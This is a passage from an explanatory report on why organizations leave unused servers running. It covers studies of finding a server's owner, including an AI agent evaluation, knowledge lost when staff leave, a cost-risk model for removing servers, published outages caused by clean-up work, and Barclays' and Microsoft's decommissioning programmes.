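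Ahlgren and colleagues expected some items to have no clear owner. The most suitable person may have just left the company, or several people may be equally suitable, and each can reasonably suggest one of the others. Employees may also refuse an item or pass it on for reasons that don't appear in any log. The paper gives no figures for how often Ownesty's suggestions were right, so it is better evidence of why ownership is hard to track than of how well software can track it.

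The method also seems likely to work worst on unused servers. It looks for people who have recently changed, repaired or used something, and an unused server may have had none for years. The remaining log entries may all come from administrators who install updates on every machine and are unlikely to know what this one was for.

### A test on 100 cloud resources

Gilat and colleagues at the security company Sola Security measured how well software can find the owners of resources such as virtual machines, disks, network gateways and security certificates. They wanted to find someone to fix the faults that security tools detect, rather than to switch off unused servers. They chose an organization that did not use the standard owner and team tags. It had 59,309 resources of the kinds that a person or team would normally look after and 73 people in its staff directory, or about 800 resources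 per person.

The researchers took two resources of each of 50 types, so only a minority were machines. Their own system had to find the people connected with each one. First, a language model proposed rules about the organization's habits, for instance that a certain tag names a code repository whose contributors work on the resource, and ordinary software tested each rule on the organization's data before accepting it. For each resource, an AI agent then used the name and settings to work out what the resource probably belonged to, and searched tickets, code changes, audit logs and staff directories for the people. If an automated process had created the resource, the agent looked for the people behind that process.

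Gilat and colleagues compared this system with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Both used the same language model. Claude Code could read the organization's live systems but received no definition of an owner and no information about the organization.

They sorted the connections into five relation patterns and gave the stronger ones more weight. The examples below apply the patterns to the competition server.

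| Relation | Example | Usual weight | Weight if the resource has an explicit owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | Somebody whose name is on the server, or whom the log shows creating it | 1 | 1 |
| Direct work | The developer who maintains the site | 1 | 0.75 |
| Indirect work | The administrator of the cloud account it runs in | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relies on it | The analyst who runs the Friday report | 0.25 | 0 |
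| Peripheral | Somebody who once mentioned it in a ticket | 0.1 | 0 |

If nobody worked directly on a resource, indirect work counted in full.

Nobody had a list of the true owners, so Gilat and colleagues pooled the candidates from both systems. They rejected anyone who had left the organization or did not appear in its directories. A language model then checked the evidence for each remaining candidate against the original records, and accepted the candidate if the records confirmed at least one piece of evidence and contradicted none.

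Weighted recall is the share of this pool's total weight that a system found. Suppose the pool for one resource contains an explicit owner (1), two developers (0.75 each) and an account administrator (0.25), for a total of 2.75. A system that found only the explicit owner and the administrator would score 1.25 out of 2.75, or 45%. Weighted precision divides the same 1.25 by the number of the system's candidates who were accepted or rejected. If the system had also proposed one person whom the check rejected, its precision would be 1.25 out of 3, or 42%.

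Sola's system reached a weighted recall of 92.1%, against 54.8% for the general-purpose agent, and a weighted precision of 86.6%, against 77.4%. It found at least one verified person for 99 of the 100 resources, compared with 89 for the other agent. The pool contained 230 verified person-resource pairs.

| Relation | Verified pairs | Found by Sola's system | Found by the general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
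| Explicit owner | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Direct work | 141 | 131 | 53 |
| Weaker relations | 40 | 20 | 29 |
| All | 230 | 198 | 130 |

Only 49 of the 230 pairs involved an explicit owner. Even if each of those belonged to a different resource, at least half the resources had nobody's name on them and no recorded creator. Both systems found nearly all the explicit owners, but they differed on the people who had worked on a resource without leaving their names on it. Tickets supported 65% of the people Sola's system found, and code changes supported 46%. The organization had never recorded who owned these resources, but its records of people's work were enough to connect almost every resource with somebody.

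Cost is unlikely to stop other organizations from trying this. Sola's system cost $0.63 per resource at list prices, not counting the initial study of the organization's habits, and the general-purpose agent cost $0.68. CIO reported in 2015 that a reasonably equipped cloud machine cost about $0.50 an hour, so a search would cost less than running such a machine for two hours.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figures. Gilat and colleagues tested their own system in one organization, on one cloud provider, and no human panel decided who the real owners were. The checking model agreed with them on all 23 borderline cases they had labelled by hand, which is reassuring, but the sample is small and the same model powered both competing systems. Recall counts only people whom at least one system found, so an owner whom both missed doesn't lower the score. The general-purpose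 agent might have done better if it had known what Gilat and colleagues meant by an owner.

The scores also suit security repairs better than decommissioning. They give little weight to people who rely on a server, and none if the server has an explicit owner, because those people can't fix a security fault. But a technician about to switch the server off most needs to hear from them. Sola's system found only half of the 40 weaker relations, which include people who rely on a resource, and the general-purpose agent found 29. None of the records they searched covered budgets or purchases, so neither system could look up who was paying.

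The test also doesn't show what would happen with abandoned machines. The resources came from a live production environment, and the tickets and code changes covered only the previous two to two and a half years. If the people who set up a server left five years ago, the tickets would not go back far enough to name them, and Sola's system would reject them even if it found their names. The system could still propose a current employee with some connection to the server, and that person might be able to approve the removal without knowing what the server was for.

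### Why a program's purpose leaves with its builders

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that some of this knowledge can only exist in people. He sees the main product of programming as the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some activity in the world, and treats the code and documents as secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a task well, explain and justify it, and answer questions about it.

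Naur supports this with two cases. In one, a group of programmers wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A second group, capable and motivated, wanted to extend it and received the full code, the documentation and personal advice from the original group. Even so, several of the second group's main proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their advice, and about ten years on, additions of many kinds had made its original structure useless.

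The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full-time for several years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Programmers at customer sites had documentation and full guidance on using the system, but they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

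Naur concludes from this that programmers who have the theory can do three things that documents can't do for them. They can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, say why each part is the way it is, and judge how best to change the program when the world changes. He says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and the loss becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

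A request to switch off a server is of this kind. The technician needs to know which activity the server supports and whether that activity still goes on, which is close to the first thing on Naur's list. But the whole company may still depend on a program that is dead in his sense. If the builders have all left, the technician has lost the best source of information about the server, and their absence doesn't show whether anyone still uses it.

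Naur goes further and says that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. Jimmy Miller notes in an essay on Naur's paper that even sympathetic readers tend to reject the claim that a theory can't be put into words. One of them is the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who agreed that programming is theory building. Naur's evidence is also thin for such a strong claim. He relies on two cases that he saw himself or heard about from people involved, and they show only that the documents were not enough for those readers.

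Decommissioning doesn't depend on the strong claim. Extending a compiler without spoiling its design takes deep understanding, but someone can switch off the competition server knowing only what it did, who used it and whether they still do. Most of that would fit in a short note. The harder question is how often anyone writes the note, and whether the next person can find and trust it.

### How much knowledge turnover removes

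In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tried to measure what software teams lose when people leave. They studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They attributed each line of code to the last person who had changed it, and counted a file as abandoned when at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left.

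At Avaya, departures left an average of 209 files abandoned per quarter, but a few bad quarters raised that average, and half the quarters had 130 or fewer. Rigby and colleagues estimated that the worst 5% of quarters would average 797 files, 3.8 times the mean. They extrapolated from a curve fitted to only eight quarters, so the exact multiple is uncertain. When they simulated departures by choosing people at random, the losses were larger than the real ones, probably because developers who have written much of a project's code are less likely to leave it.

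Nassif and Robillard (2017), in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the study on Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and seven other open-source projects, including Linux. They found the same pattern, with the worst quarters averaging between 1.9 and 11.4 times the mean. In seven of the eight projects, at least 25% of the abandoned files were still there and still abandoned two years later, and in five projects more than half were.

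These studies count files, not servers, and they measure knowledge only indirectly. Wilson (2021) notes in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a review of the 2016 paper, that changes to files may not show very accurately who understands what. A reviewer or tester may know a file well without having edited it. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) corrects part of this by counting people who reviewed changes as well as those who wrote them, and finds that ordinary code review already reduces the number of files at risk.

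Servers probably get less of this protection. Several people may learn what each machine is for if a team keeps its server settings in files that colleagues review. But when one administrator sets up a machine by hand, nobody else has to look at it, and what that person knows about it is lost when they leave.

Rigby and colleagues also looked at who takes over abandoned files. Of the developers who did, 81% at Avaya and 54% at Chrome had been on the project for at least a year. Their method for recommending a successor chose the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. But a developer takes over an abandoned file because it needs a change. An unused server seldom needs one, so there may never be a reason for anyone to take it over.

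The person who knew the answer may also still work at the organization. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and collected 41 situations in which a departure had cost a team some knowledge. In some of them the developer had only moved to another team, but the loss was as complete as if they had left the company. One interviewee said that if he emailed a developer about a feature from ten years earlier, the developer would have no idea what he was talking about. Forgetting can also happen much faster. At one company, four developers who went from working full-time on a project to a few hours a month found that they had forgotten things they had never written down.

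Some interviewees were also reluctant to contact people who had left the company. One said that the team could probably have reached a former colleague, but tried not to involve former employees unless it had no choice. Some former employees were glad to help, and one retired developer offered to write down what his successors needed to know. Robillard recruited the companies through personal contacts, and only nine of the 27 interviewees answered a follow-up questionnaire about his findings, though most of those nine agreed with them. The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but can't show how often.

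### What documentation can replace

Documentation can sometimes replace the knowledge of someone who has left. A software architect told Robillard that if the team had a document explaining a feature, "we have no problem". But most of the interviewees who discussed documentation described problems with it, such as missing files, out-of-date descriptions, and recordings in a format that nobody was sure how to play. At one company, staff cleared out a departing employee's files and deleted the recorded explanations along with them. Another interviewee sometimes had to ask an expert where the documentation was.

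Experienced staff may be too busy to write down what they know. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of a national space research centre, six of ten participants said that the centre lost knowledge about past failures because developers kept joining and leaving. Its documentation was spread over several systems, and one senior participant said that the experienced engineers didn't have time to record what they knew. The study is about lessons from failures, but engineers would have to record a server's purpose during the same working hours.

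Even a complete note may not mean much to a reader who has never done the work. One manager told Robillard that she had kept notes on a program she had never run herself, and later had to work out what they meant. This supports a weaker version of Naur's view, that documents help most when the reader already knows something about the subject. A note about a server might therefore be much more useful to a colleague on the same team than to a contractor doing an audit.

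Records that people make while doing other work, such as tickets and code changes, avoid some of these problems. They take no extra time to write, and they carry a date and usually a name. Robillard's interviewees often fell back on old emails and support cases but found them slow to search. The Sola study suggests that software can now do much of that searching. These records are good for finding out whom to ask but less reliable for finding out why somebody wanted a machine, since a ticket may contain only "new server, as discussed".

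A note also describes a server only as it was on the day somebody wrote it. A technician might learn from it that the marketing manager asked for the machine and that it ran the competition site. But if the analyst set up the Friday report six months later, the report would not be in the note, and the note could not show whether the sales team still reads it. CIO recommends that the IT department ask every owner once a year whether the organization still needs the server. That would reach most owners before they move on or forget, but the marketing manager could answer correctly only if she knew about the analyst's report.

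## Why do people leave a server running when they suspect it is unused?

An administrator may leave a server running despite months of readings that show little activity, a record linking it to a closed project, and a former user who thinks it can be removed. Some people in the industry attribute this to fear of causing an outage if somebody still needs the server. Others attribute it to a lack of reward, because removing a server takes work and the person who does it gains little.

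Fear of an outage and lack of reward are separate reasons to leave a server running. An administrator who became certain that nobody needed the server would no longer fear an outage, but would still get no reward for the long work of switching it off.

### How sure does a company need to be?

Suppose there is a chance p that somebody still needs the server. If nobody does, switching it off saves the company an amount S. If somebody does, the company loses an amount L, which covers the outage and the work of bringing the server back. On average, switching it off gains the company (1 − p) × S − p × L. That is more than zero only when:

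p < S / (S + L)

Suppose that switching off an unused server saves $3,000, while switching off one that somebody needs causes an outage that costs $100,000. The company should then switch a server off only if the probability that somebody needs it is below 3,000 / 103,000, or about 3%. If staff can restore the server within minutes and a mistake costs only $2,000, the limit rises to 60%, so the company should switch off even a server that is slightly more likely than not to be needed.

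The monitoring test in the earlier example produced a list of 178 machines, about a quarter of which were still in use. The table shows what the company would gain or lose by switching them all off, depending on the cost of wrongly switching off a machine.

| Cost of each mistake (L) | Limit on p | Result of switching off all 178 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3% | Loss of $3.9 million |
| $20,000 | 13% | Loss of $455,000 |
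| $9,400 | 24% | About even |
| $2,000 | 60% | Gain of $319,000 |
| $500 | 86% | Gain of $384,000 |

The list is the same in every row, but whether the company should act on it depends on whether a mistake costs more than about $9,400.

The $3,000 is high for a single year. *AOL Retires 9,500 Servers in Uptime Roundup* (Miller, 2012) reports that AOL, the internet company, retired 9,484 servers in under six months and put its savings on power, maintenance and licences at $5.05 million. That is about $530 a server, plus roughly $130 from selling the equipment. CIO's *Unplug ghost servers, save bundle* reports that the British bank Barclays removed 9,124 servers in 2013 and saved $4.5 million on power and $1.3 million on hardware maintenance, or about $640 a server. Both are well below the Uptime Institute's older estimate of $2,500 a year, partly because Barclays' figure leaves out licences.

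The $3,000 saving assumes that the server would otherwise have stayed on for five years, at $600 a year. If the company was going to empty the room in a year anyway, the highest error rate at which switching off saves money falls to 0.6% if a mistake causes the $100,000 outage, and to 23% if the server can be quickly restored. The list's error rate is just above 23%, so even with cheap mistakes the company would do slightly better to leave those machines on.

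L is also an average over mistakes with very different costs. Suppose 19 out of 20 wrong shutdowns cost $500, because a colleague complains and an administrator turns the server back on, and one in 20 costs $100,000. The average is $5,475, and the limit is 35%. The company should therefore switch off the whole list, for an expected net gain of about $170,000, even though it should also expect about two $100,000 outages. People across the company would hear about the outages, while the savings would appear only as a slightly lower power bill.

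The company can pay somebody to investigate before it decides. If switching off a server in use would cost $100,000, and a server suspected of being unused has a 24% chance of being in use, the company will leave it on without a check and save nothing. A conclusive check would let the company save $3,000 in the 76% of cases where the server is unused. The check is therefore worth up to about $2,300 per server, which would pay for several days of an administrator's time.

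### The same decision for an employee

The employee who decides seldom receives the $3,000 or pays the $100,000. If the employee gets credit R for a correct removal and blame B for a wrong one, the same reasoning gives a limit of R / (R + B). With no credit, the limit is zero, so any chance of an outage is enough reason to leave the server on.

Suppose the administrator does get a little credit for switching off an unused server, worth $50, and that blame for an outage would be as bad as losing $2,000. Switching the server off is then worthwhile for the administrator only if the chance that somebody needs it is below 2.4%. If staff can restore the server easily, the limit for the company is still 60%. An administrator who thinks the chance is 10% will therefore sensibly keep the server on, even though this is wasteful for the company.

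The effort of removing the server lowers the limit further. If the employee values that effort at E, the limit becomes (R − E) / (R + B). With $40 of effort, it falls from 2.4% to 0.5%. With $60 of effort, the employee is worse off removing the server even if p is zero. In this formula, B represents fear, and R and E represent the lack of reward. If E is larger than R, the employee won't remove the server even when B is zero.

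The employee's limit matches the company's only if credit and blame are in the same proportion as S and L. An employee who took a 1% share of both would gain $30 from a correct removal and lose $20 from a wrong one, so their limit would also be 60%. Few companies could arrange this exactly, but a manager can get closer to it by praising removals or by not punishing careful mistakes.

Several employees usually have to agree to remove a server, and some accept less risk than others. If a removal needs five approvals, the most cautious of the five can block it. That person may run an application with no connection to the server, and so have nothing to gain from the removal.

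### Outages that began with clean-up work

These sums matter largely because removals sometimes go wrong. Several large technology companies have published accounts of outages that began when they tried to remove something old.

On 15 April 2020, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, told technicians to remove all the equipment in one data-centre cabinet (Cloudflare, 2020). The cabinet held inactive servers with no live data, but it also held a patch panel, a board of cable sockets that carried all the data centre's links to Cloudflare's other sites. A technician unplugged those cables within three minutes. Websites that used Cloudflare kept working, but customers couldn't log in or change their settings.

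In April 2022, the software company Atlassian (2022) tried to delete an old application that it had built into one of its newer products. The team requesting the deletion gave the team carrying it out the IDs of customers' entire sites instead of the application's IDs. The deletion software accepted both kinds of ID and gave no warning. In 23 minutes it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

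A one-word error caused an outage of Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software teams, in Brazil in May 2023. According to Microsoft's account, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, a daily job deleted old snapshots, copies of databases that engineers make for testing. During a software update, somebody replaced the command that deletes a database with one that deletes the server hosting it. The job then deleted a server with 17 databases that customers were using.

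*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes another such outage. Cloudflare staff removed customers' own blocks of internet addresses by hand when asked. Engineers wrote a program to do this, partly because the manual work was risky. The program was meant to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value in the request blank, received a list of every block, and began deleting them all. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it.

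In all these cases, the company was right that it no longer needed what it meant to remove, but it caused damage by removing something else as well. Two other companies removed things that were still in use.

On 5 August 2025, GitHub, which hosts software projects, deleted a column from a database table. Its own code no longer used the column directly, but a layer of software between the code and the database still referred to it, and at the peak about 4% of requests to the site failed (GitHub, 2025). Three weeks later, despite this experience, GitHub deleted a column from another table and the same thing happened. This time, an average of 36% of requests to Copilot, its programming assistant, failed (GitHub, 2025).

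AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a more complicated mistake. AWS keeps plans that list the network addresses of its database service, DynamoDB, and several copies of one program put the newest plan into effect. On 19 October 2025 one copy was running very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a newer one and was deleting old plans. That copy deleted the late plan, which had just come into force, so customers' software could no longer find the database.

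A technician can make the same mistake with a server. For example, the owner confirms in March that nobody needs it, a colleague starts using it in May, and the technician switches it off in June.

| Outage | What the company meant to remove | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, April 2020 | Inactive servers | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | An old application | Up to 14 days |
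| Azure DevOps, May 2023 | Old database copies | Over 10 hours |
| GitHub, 5 August 2025 | A database column | 32 minutes |
| GitHub, 27 August 2025 | A database column | 42 minutes |
| AWS, October 2025 | An old list of addresses | Nearly 3 hours, with knock-on faults for over 14 |
| Tuber and Trumic, February 2026 | Address blocks awaiting deletion | 6 hours 7 minutes |

### Why backups and reviews don't remove the fear

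In several of these outages, having a backup did not make L small. Atlassian had good backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But its staff, who could restore one deleted site, had never had to restore hundreds together, and their first method took about 70 steps. The deletion had also removed some customers' contact details, so Atlassian couldn't easily reach them and they couldn't file support requests in the normal way. Cloudflare lost no settings in 2020, but its staff spent time working out which cables the technicians should plug back in, because nobody had labelled them. A backup lowers L only if staff have practised restoring from it and can do it quickly.

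Reviews and tests had also missed the mistakes. Atlassian's reviewers checked how the script called the deletion software but not the list of identifiers. A first run on 30 sites worked because it used a list compiled before the misunderstanding. Microsoft ran its update internally without trouble because no snapshot there was old enough to trigger the faulty command. Cloudflare's engineers tested the removal as a customer would do it, but did not test the program running on its own. Approvers therefore have some reason to trust a removal that has passed review and testing, but less than the paperwork suggests.

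The rule so far counts only the risk that somebody needs the server, but the outages show that it should also count the risk that a removal damages something else, whether or not the server is in use. Suppose that this happens in one removal in 1,000 and the damage costs $1 million. That adds $1,000 to the average cost of a removal, and in the example where staff can restore the server quickly, it lowers the limit from 60% to 40%. If it happened in one removal in 300, the added cost would be about $3,300, which is more than the saving, so the company would lose money on average even by removing servers that it knew to be unused. Clear instructions and labelled cables can reduce this risk, but better monitoring can't, because the risk doesn't depend on p.

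But the published accounts don't show how often removals go wrong, because companies write about outages that customers noticed, not about old servers they removed without trouble. The companies are also unusually large, and only the 2020 Cloudflare outage began with the removal of physical servers. Most of the others involved software that could delete hundreds of things before anyone stopped it. A technician who switches off one server by hand can usually do much less damage. Still, the accounts show that a removal can go badly wrong even after a company has checked that nobody needs what it is removing, so an administrator's worry about this isn't irrational.

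Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, calls clean-up "always an inherently dangerous process" in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026). He thinks people's incentives push them towards leaving old code and data in place, in the spirit of Chesterton's fence, the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to take down a fence until you know why somebody put it up. If everyone who built a server has left, nobody may ever be able to find out why it was set up, and a cautious administrator who follows the advice strictly will keep it for good.

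Hochstein adds that not cleaning up is also risky. In the rule, the expected cost of an attack through a neglected server belongs in S, because switching the server off avoids it. If there is a 1% chance that leaving the server on leads to a $200,000 break-in, S rises by $2,000. But the employee's own calculation may not change, because an attack might come years later, and investigators would be more likely to ask why nobody had updated the server than who had decided not to remove it.

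### Do people judge harm from acting more severely?

Some of the reluctance may come from omission bias, a general tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that results from acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to decide whether to give an imaginary child a vaccine that could itself kill. Many were reluctant even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease it prevented.

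Later work gives the idea mixed support. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, criticized how the earlier experiments asked the question, and found no general bias against vaccinating in their own experiments. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, repeated a different classic experiment, in which one person harms another either by acting or by deliberately staying silent. Participants judged the harm more immoral, and the person more responsible for it, when the person had acted.

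The result on blame seems more relevant to servers than the one on vaccines. If managers and colleagues blame people more for harm they caused than for harm they allowed, B is large for switching a server off and small for leaving it on. Even an unbiased administrator would then have good reason to leave it on. But none of these experiments involved IT staff, and a server is a much less emotional subject than a child's life.

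We also don't need omission bias to explain most of what administrators do. If switching off a server would save $3,000 but could cause a $100,000 outage, an unbiased company would keep the server running even if there were only a 10% chance that it was in use. To show bias, a researcher would need to find people who refused a shutdown that was clearly worth the risk to them personally, and that would be hard to establish from company records.

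### What Barclays found

The best account of the fear of switching off servers inside one company comes from an interview with Paul Nally, a director at Barclays, in CIO's *EPA urges efficiency, many data centers still far from it*, a 2014 article that first ran in Computerworld. Barclays had taken over the North American business of Lehman Brothers, and from about 2009 it had to merge two sets of systems, many of them duplicates.

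Removals at Barclays were chaotic at first. Shutting down one database server could involve up to a dozen tickets, electronic requests on which different teams sign off their part of a job, and these came in no particular order. If each of 12 tickets had a 95% chance of going through without a delay, only 54% of removals would go smoothly. Barclays brought in software that sent the work to each team in turn: the database administrators, the storage team, the people who looked after the operating system, and those who removed the hardware.

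Nally said the biggest obstacle was "people's reluctance to click the approve button". The bank responded by spreading each removal over three weekends, to make it reversible and as safe as it could. On the first weekend, staff checked that the server was where the records placed it. On the second, an automated process shut it down, and on the third, staff took it out of the rack. If the shutdown turned out to be a mistake, staff could turn the server back on before the third weekend. Nally said the reluctance then "sort of abated".

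Barclays lowered L in the rule, so an approver could accept a higher chance of error. Apart from confirming a server's location, it didn't make anyone surer that the server was unused. This fits the idea that people had been holding back because a mistake would be expensive.

Barclays' programme removed about 5,500 servers in 2012, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Barclays ‘Fires’ 9,000 Idle Servers From Data Centers*, and 9,124 in 2013, according to Mission Critical's *Barclays, Sun Life Financial Win Uptime Institute's Third Annual Server Roundup* (2014). The servers removed in 2013 were 12% to 17% of all the bank's servers, which implies a total of 54,000 to 76,000. The removed servers had drawn 2.5 megawatts and would have filled 588 racks. Data Center Knowledge puts the power saving at $5.4 million and CIO puts it at $4.5 million, but neither explains how the bank calculated it.

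Nally admitted some errors in the early removals but said results improved steadily as staff followed the same plan each time. He did not say how many errors there were. A count would have been valuable because 9,124 removals in a year are enough to measure quite a low error rate. Ten serious errors, for example, would be a rate of about one in 900.

The story calls for caution because it comes from the manager of a programme that had just won an award, and the interview gives no figures for how long approvals took before and after the change. Some of the servers were probably still doing useful work. The Uptime Institute's *Server Decommissioning Workshop* quotes Nally on the savings when the bank would "eliminate or virtualize a server", so the total may include machines whose work moved to a virtual machine. In the same years, Barclays also assigned two people to manage removals full-time,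 built an internal web page to simplify the process and track results, and ran a large campaign to make staff care about costs.

Nally thought safety was only part of the answer. Turning something off is a risk, he said, "so you have to have some skin in the game to accept that risk". The campaign was meant to give people a reason to take that risk. In the formula for the employee, reversible shutdowns lowered B and the campaign raised R.

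### Who pays for the server and who does the work

In many organizations, the savings from removing a server are split between several budgets, none of which belongs to the person who does the work. The table lists the costs from the Uptime Institute's older estimate, adds the work of removal, and shows who might pay for each.

| Cost | Who often pays | Why removing one server may not lower it soon |
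|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | The facilities team, which runs the building | One server barely changes the bill |
| Licences | Whoever negotiates software contracts | The contract may run until renewal |
| Hardware maintenance | The infrastructure team | The contract may cover the whole fleet |
| Work of removing the server | Operations staff | They spend the hours straight away |

Operations staff spend time removing an unused server, but the facilities team gets most of the savings on the power bill. Economists call this a split incentive. Mission Critical's *Uptime Institute Announces Winners of Second Annual Server Roundup* calls the "corporate disconnect between IT and Facilities Operations" one of the industry's consistent challenges. Bringing the two departments together was one reason the Uptime Institute created the contest that Barclays and AOL won.

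The saving can also be too small to cover the work. Sun Life removed 441 servers and saved $100,000 on power, according to Cisco, or about $230 a server. If a removal takes ten hours of staff time at a hypothetical $80 an hour, it costs $800, which the power savings alone would take more than three years to repay. Savings on licences and maintenance would shorten that time, but only after someone had renegotiated the contracts.

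A large programme can spread its costs over many servers. If the two full-time staff at Barclays cost the bank $150,000 each, that is $33 for each of the 9,124 servers, against savings of about $640 per server. The full cost was higher because other teams still had to do the technical work, but software had already put their tasks in order. An administrator who notices a single unused server has to find the owner, write the requests and chase the approvals alone. A company may therefore benefit from removing thousands of servers even if no employee would gain from removing one.

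Removing unused servers also competes with work that has a deadline. If a team is late setting up a new payment system, customers and managers complain, but nobody complains when an unused server stays on for another month. At Comcast, where the same people did installations and removals, a manager who wanted more servers removed would have had to accept slower installations or hire more staff.

Removing old equipment does become urgent when it gets in the way. Nally said that removing thousands of obsolete servers created the capacity the bank needed for new ones, and CIO reports that the removal also freed more than 20,000 network ports. When a data centre is full, clearing out a rack lets the operations team install its next system without waiting for space, a benefit it doesn't get when there is plenty of room. We therefore expect unused servers to stay longer in half-empty data centres,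 but none of the surveys compares these with full ones.

Furneaux and Wade (2011), in *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, surveyed senior IT managers in the United States about replacing systems. The managers were more likely to plan a replacement if the system had shortcomings in what it could do, if support for it was hard to get, or if it had few technical ties to other systems. People rarely notice shortcomings in an unused server, because nobody is asking it to do anything. The finding about technical ties is closer to a fear of breaking something, since a system with many connections is harder to remove safely. However, the survey covers intentions to replace systems, and companies may treat a server that needs no replacement differently.

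Managers who believe they have few unused servers have little reason to pay for a search. In an Uptime Institute survey that CIO reported in 2014, about 60% of respondents thought fewer than 5% of their servers were comatose, and nearly 25% put the share at 10% or more. Koomey told the magazine that the true shares were probably much higher, because most operators didn't know how many servers they had. Hypertec's *A Tale of Two Data Centers*, based on the institute's 2013 survey, reports that 86% of owners believed they had only a small number of comatose servers.

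A manager's estimate of how many servers are unused strongly affects whether a clean-up looks worthwhile. Suppose a company has 5,000 servers and would save $640 a year for each unused one it switched off. If the manager thinks 2% are unused, the expected saving is $64,000 a year, which might not pay for one employee. If the true share is 25%, as Koomey and Taylor measured in their larger sample, the saving would be $800,000 a year. The manager could reject the clean-up for sound financial reasons and never learn that the estimate was wrong.

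But split budgets can't be the whole explanation. A team that rents cloud machines on its own account does the work of removing them and keeps the saving, and its bill falls almost at once. The cloud managers in Flexera's survey still reported a lot of waste, though not all of it came from unused machines. Many teams seem to waste money even when it comes from their own budget.

### Where each explanation fits

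People at Barclays seem to have been reluctant to approve removing servers because they were afraid. Clicking a button takes a few seconds, so effort can hardly have been the obstacle, and people became more willing to approve after the bank made removals reversible. Checking carefully before clicking does take more work, and the cost campaign may also have made people more willing. But Nally named reluctance to approve as the biggest obstacle, even though the company already wanted the servers gone and had software to organize the work.

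Fear of an outage is a much weaker explanation for keeping servers that somebody has already switched off. The financial company IDC described was still paying for 50 virtual machines, or for their storage, months after somebody had turned them off. Turning them off was the risky step, and there was no sign that anyone had complained. Similarly, Comcast had "decommissioned" machines that never left its data centres. Some people may have kept such machines in case they needed the data, but more probably nobody had a reason to finish getting rid of them.

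Lack of reward also explains better than fear why some companies never look for unused servers. In the Uptime Institute's 2014 survey, 45% of respondents ran no scheduled audits. A manager who hasn't identified any unused servers has no particular shutdown to fear. A few managers may avoid looking because a list of suspected unused servers would force them to make awkward decisions, but a simpler explanation is that most expected to find little and had other things to do.

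The cause of the fall from 34% to 8% in Koomey and Taylor's four facilities is harder to identify. Showing managers measurements didn't reduce the harm a mistaken shutdown could do, so if fear of that harm had been the main obstacle, we might expect more of the servers to have stayed on. But good measurements also lower p by showing which servers nobody connects to, which makes a shutdown less frightening. They also show managers how much money is at stake. The study has no comparison group that could separate these effects.

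Fear of causing an outage and the lack of reward for removing servers also reinforce each other. In the example with the $100,000 outage, a check that settled whether anyone needed the server was worth up to $2,300 to the company. The administrator would have to spend two or three days tracing connections and asking former users, all to remove one machine that nobody had complained about. An administrator with other deadlines will probably skip the check, and without it, a 24% chance of causing an outage is a good reason to leave the server on.

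## What has got unused servers switched off?

A remedy that works can help show why unused servers were left on. If a company only gives its managers better measurements and the unused servers then get switched off, the managers probably didn't know about them. If servers get switched off once staff no longer need an owner's consent, missing owners were probably the obstacle.

Most companies changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change got servers switched off. The companies also wrote most of the published accounts themselves, and none left a similar group of servers alone for comparison. Some of the servers they removed would have been removed anyway, for instance when the hardware failed.

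### Microsoft's scream test

Around 2015, Microsoft was moving its own IT systems from its data centres to Azure and didn't want to pay to move unused servers. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) describes how staff found them.

Microsoft's IT staff began by sorting servers into five groups by how much people used them: frozen, cold, warm, hot or on fire. They applied fixed thresholds to processor, network and disk readings that monitoring software collected every day. A server counted as frozen if it used 0% to 2% of its processor capacity around the clock, according to staff quoted in *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (kurtsh, 2022). Staff kept a list of exceptions for machines that were supposed to be idle, such as disaster-recovery servers.

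They then looked in the company's CMDB for a recorded owner. Microsoft found that owners typically said they needed their servers, though some agreed to retire them. It called some of the claims of need "asset hoarding". Owners who aren't charged for a server have no financial reason to give it up.

For a server that still looked unused, staff withdrew its functions in four stages, usually a week apart.

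| Week | What staff did | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showed a message at login asking the user to contact the IT department | Anyone who logged in |
| 2 | Made the server restart every four hours | Anyone whose work the restarts interrupted |
| 3 | Disabled all its services | Everyone who depended on it |
| 4 | Asked for permission to decommission it | Whoever had the authority to approve |

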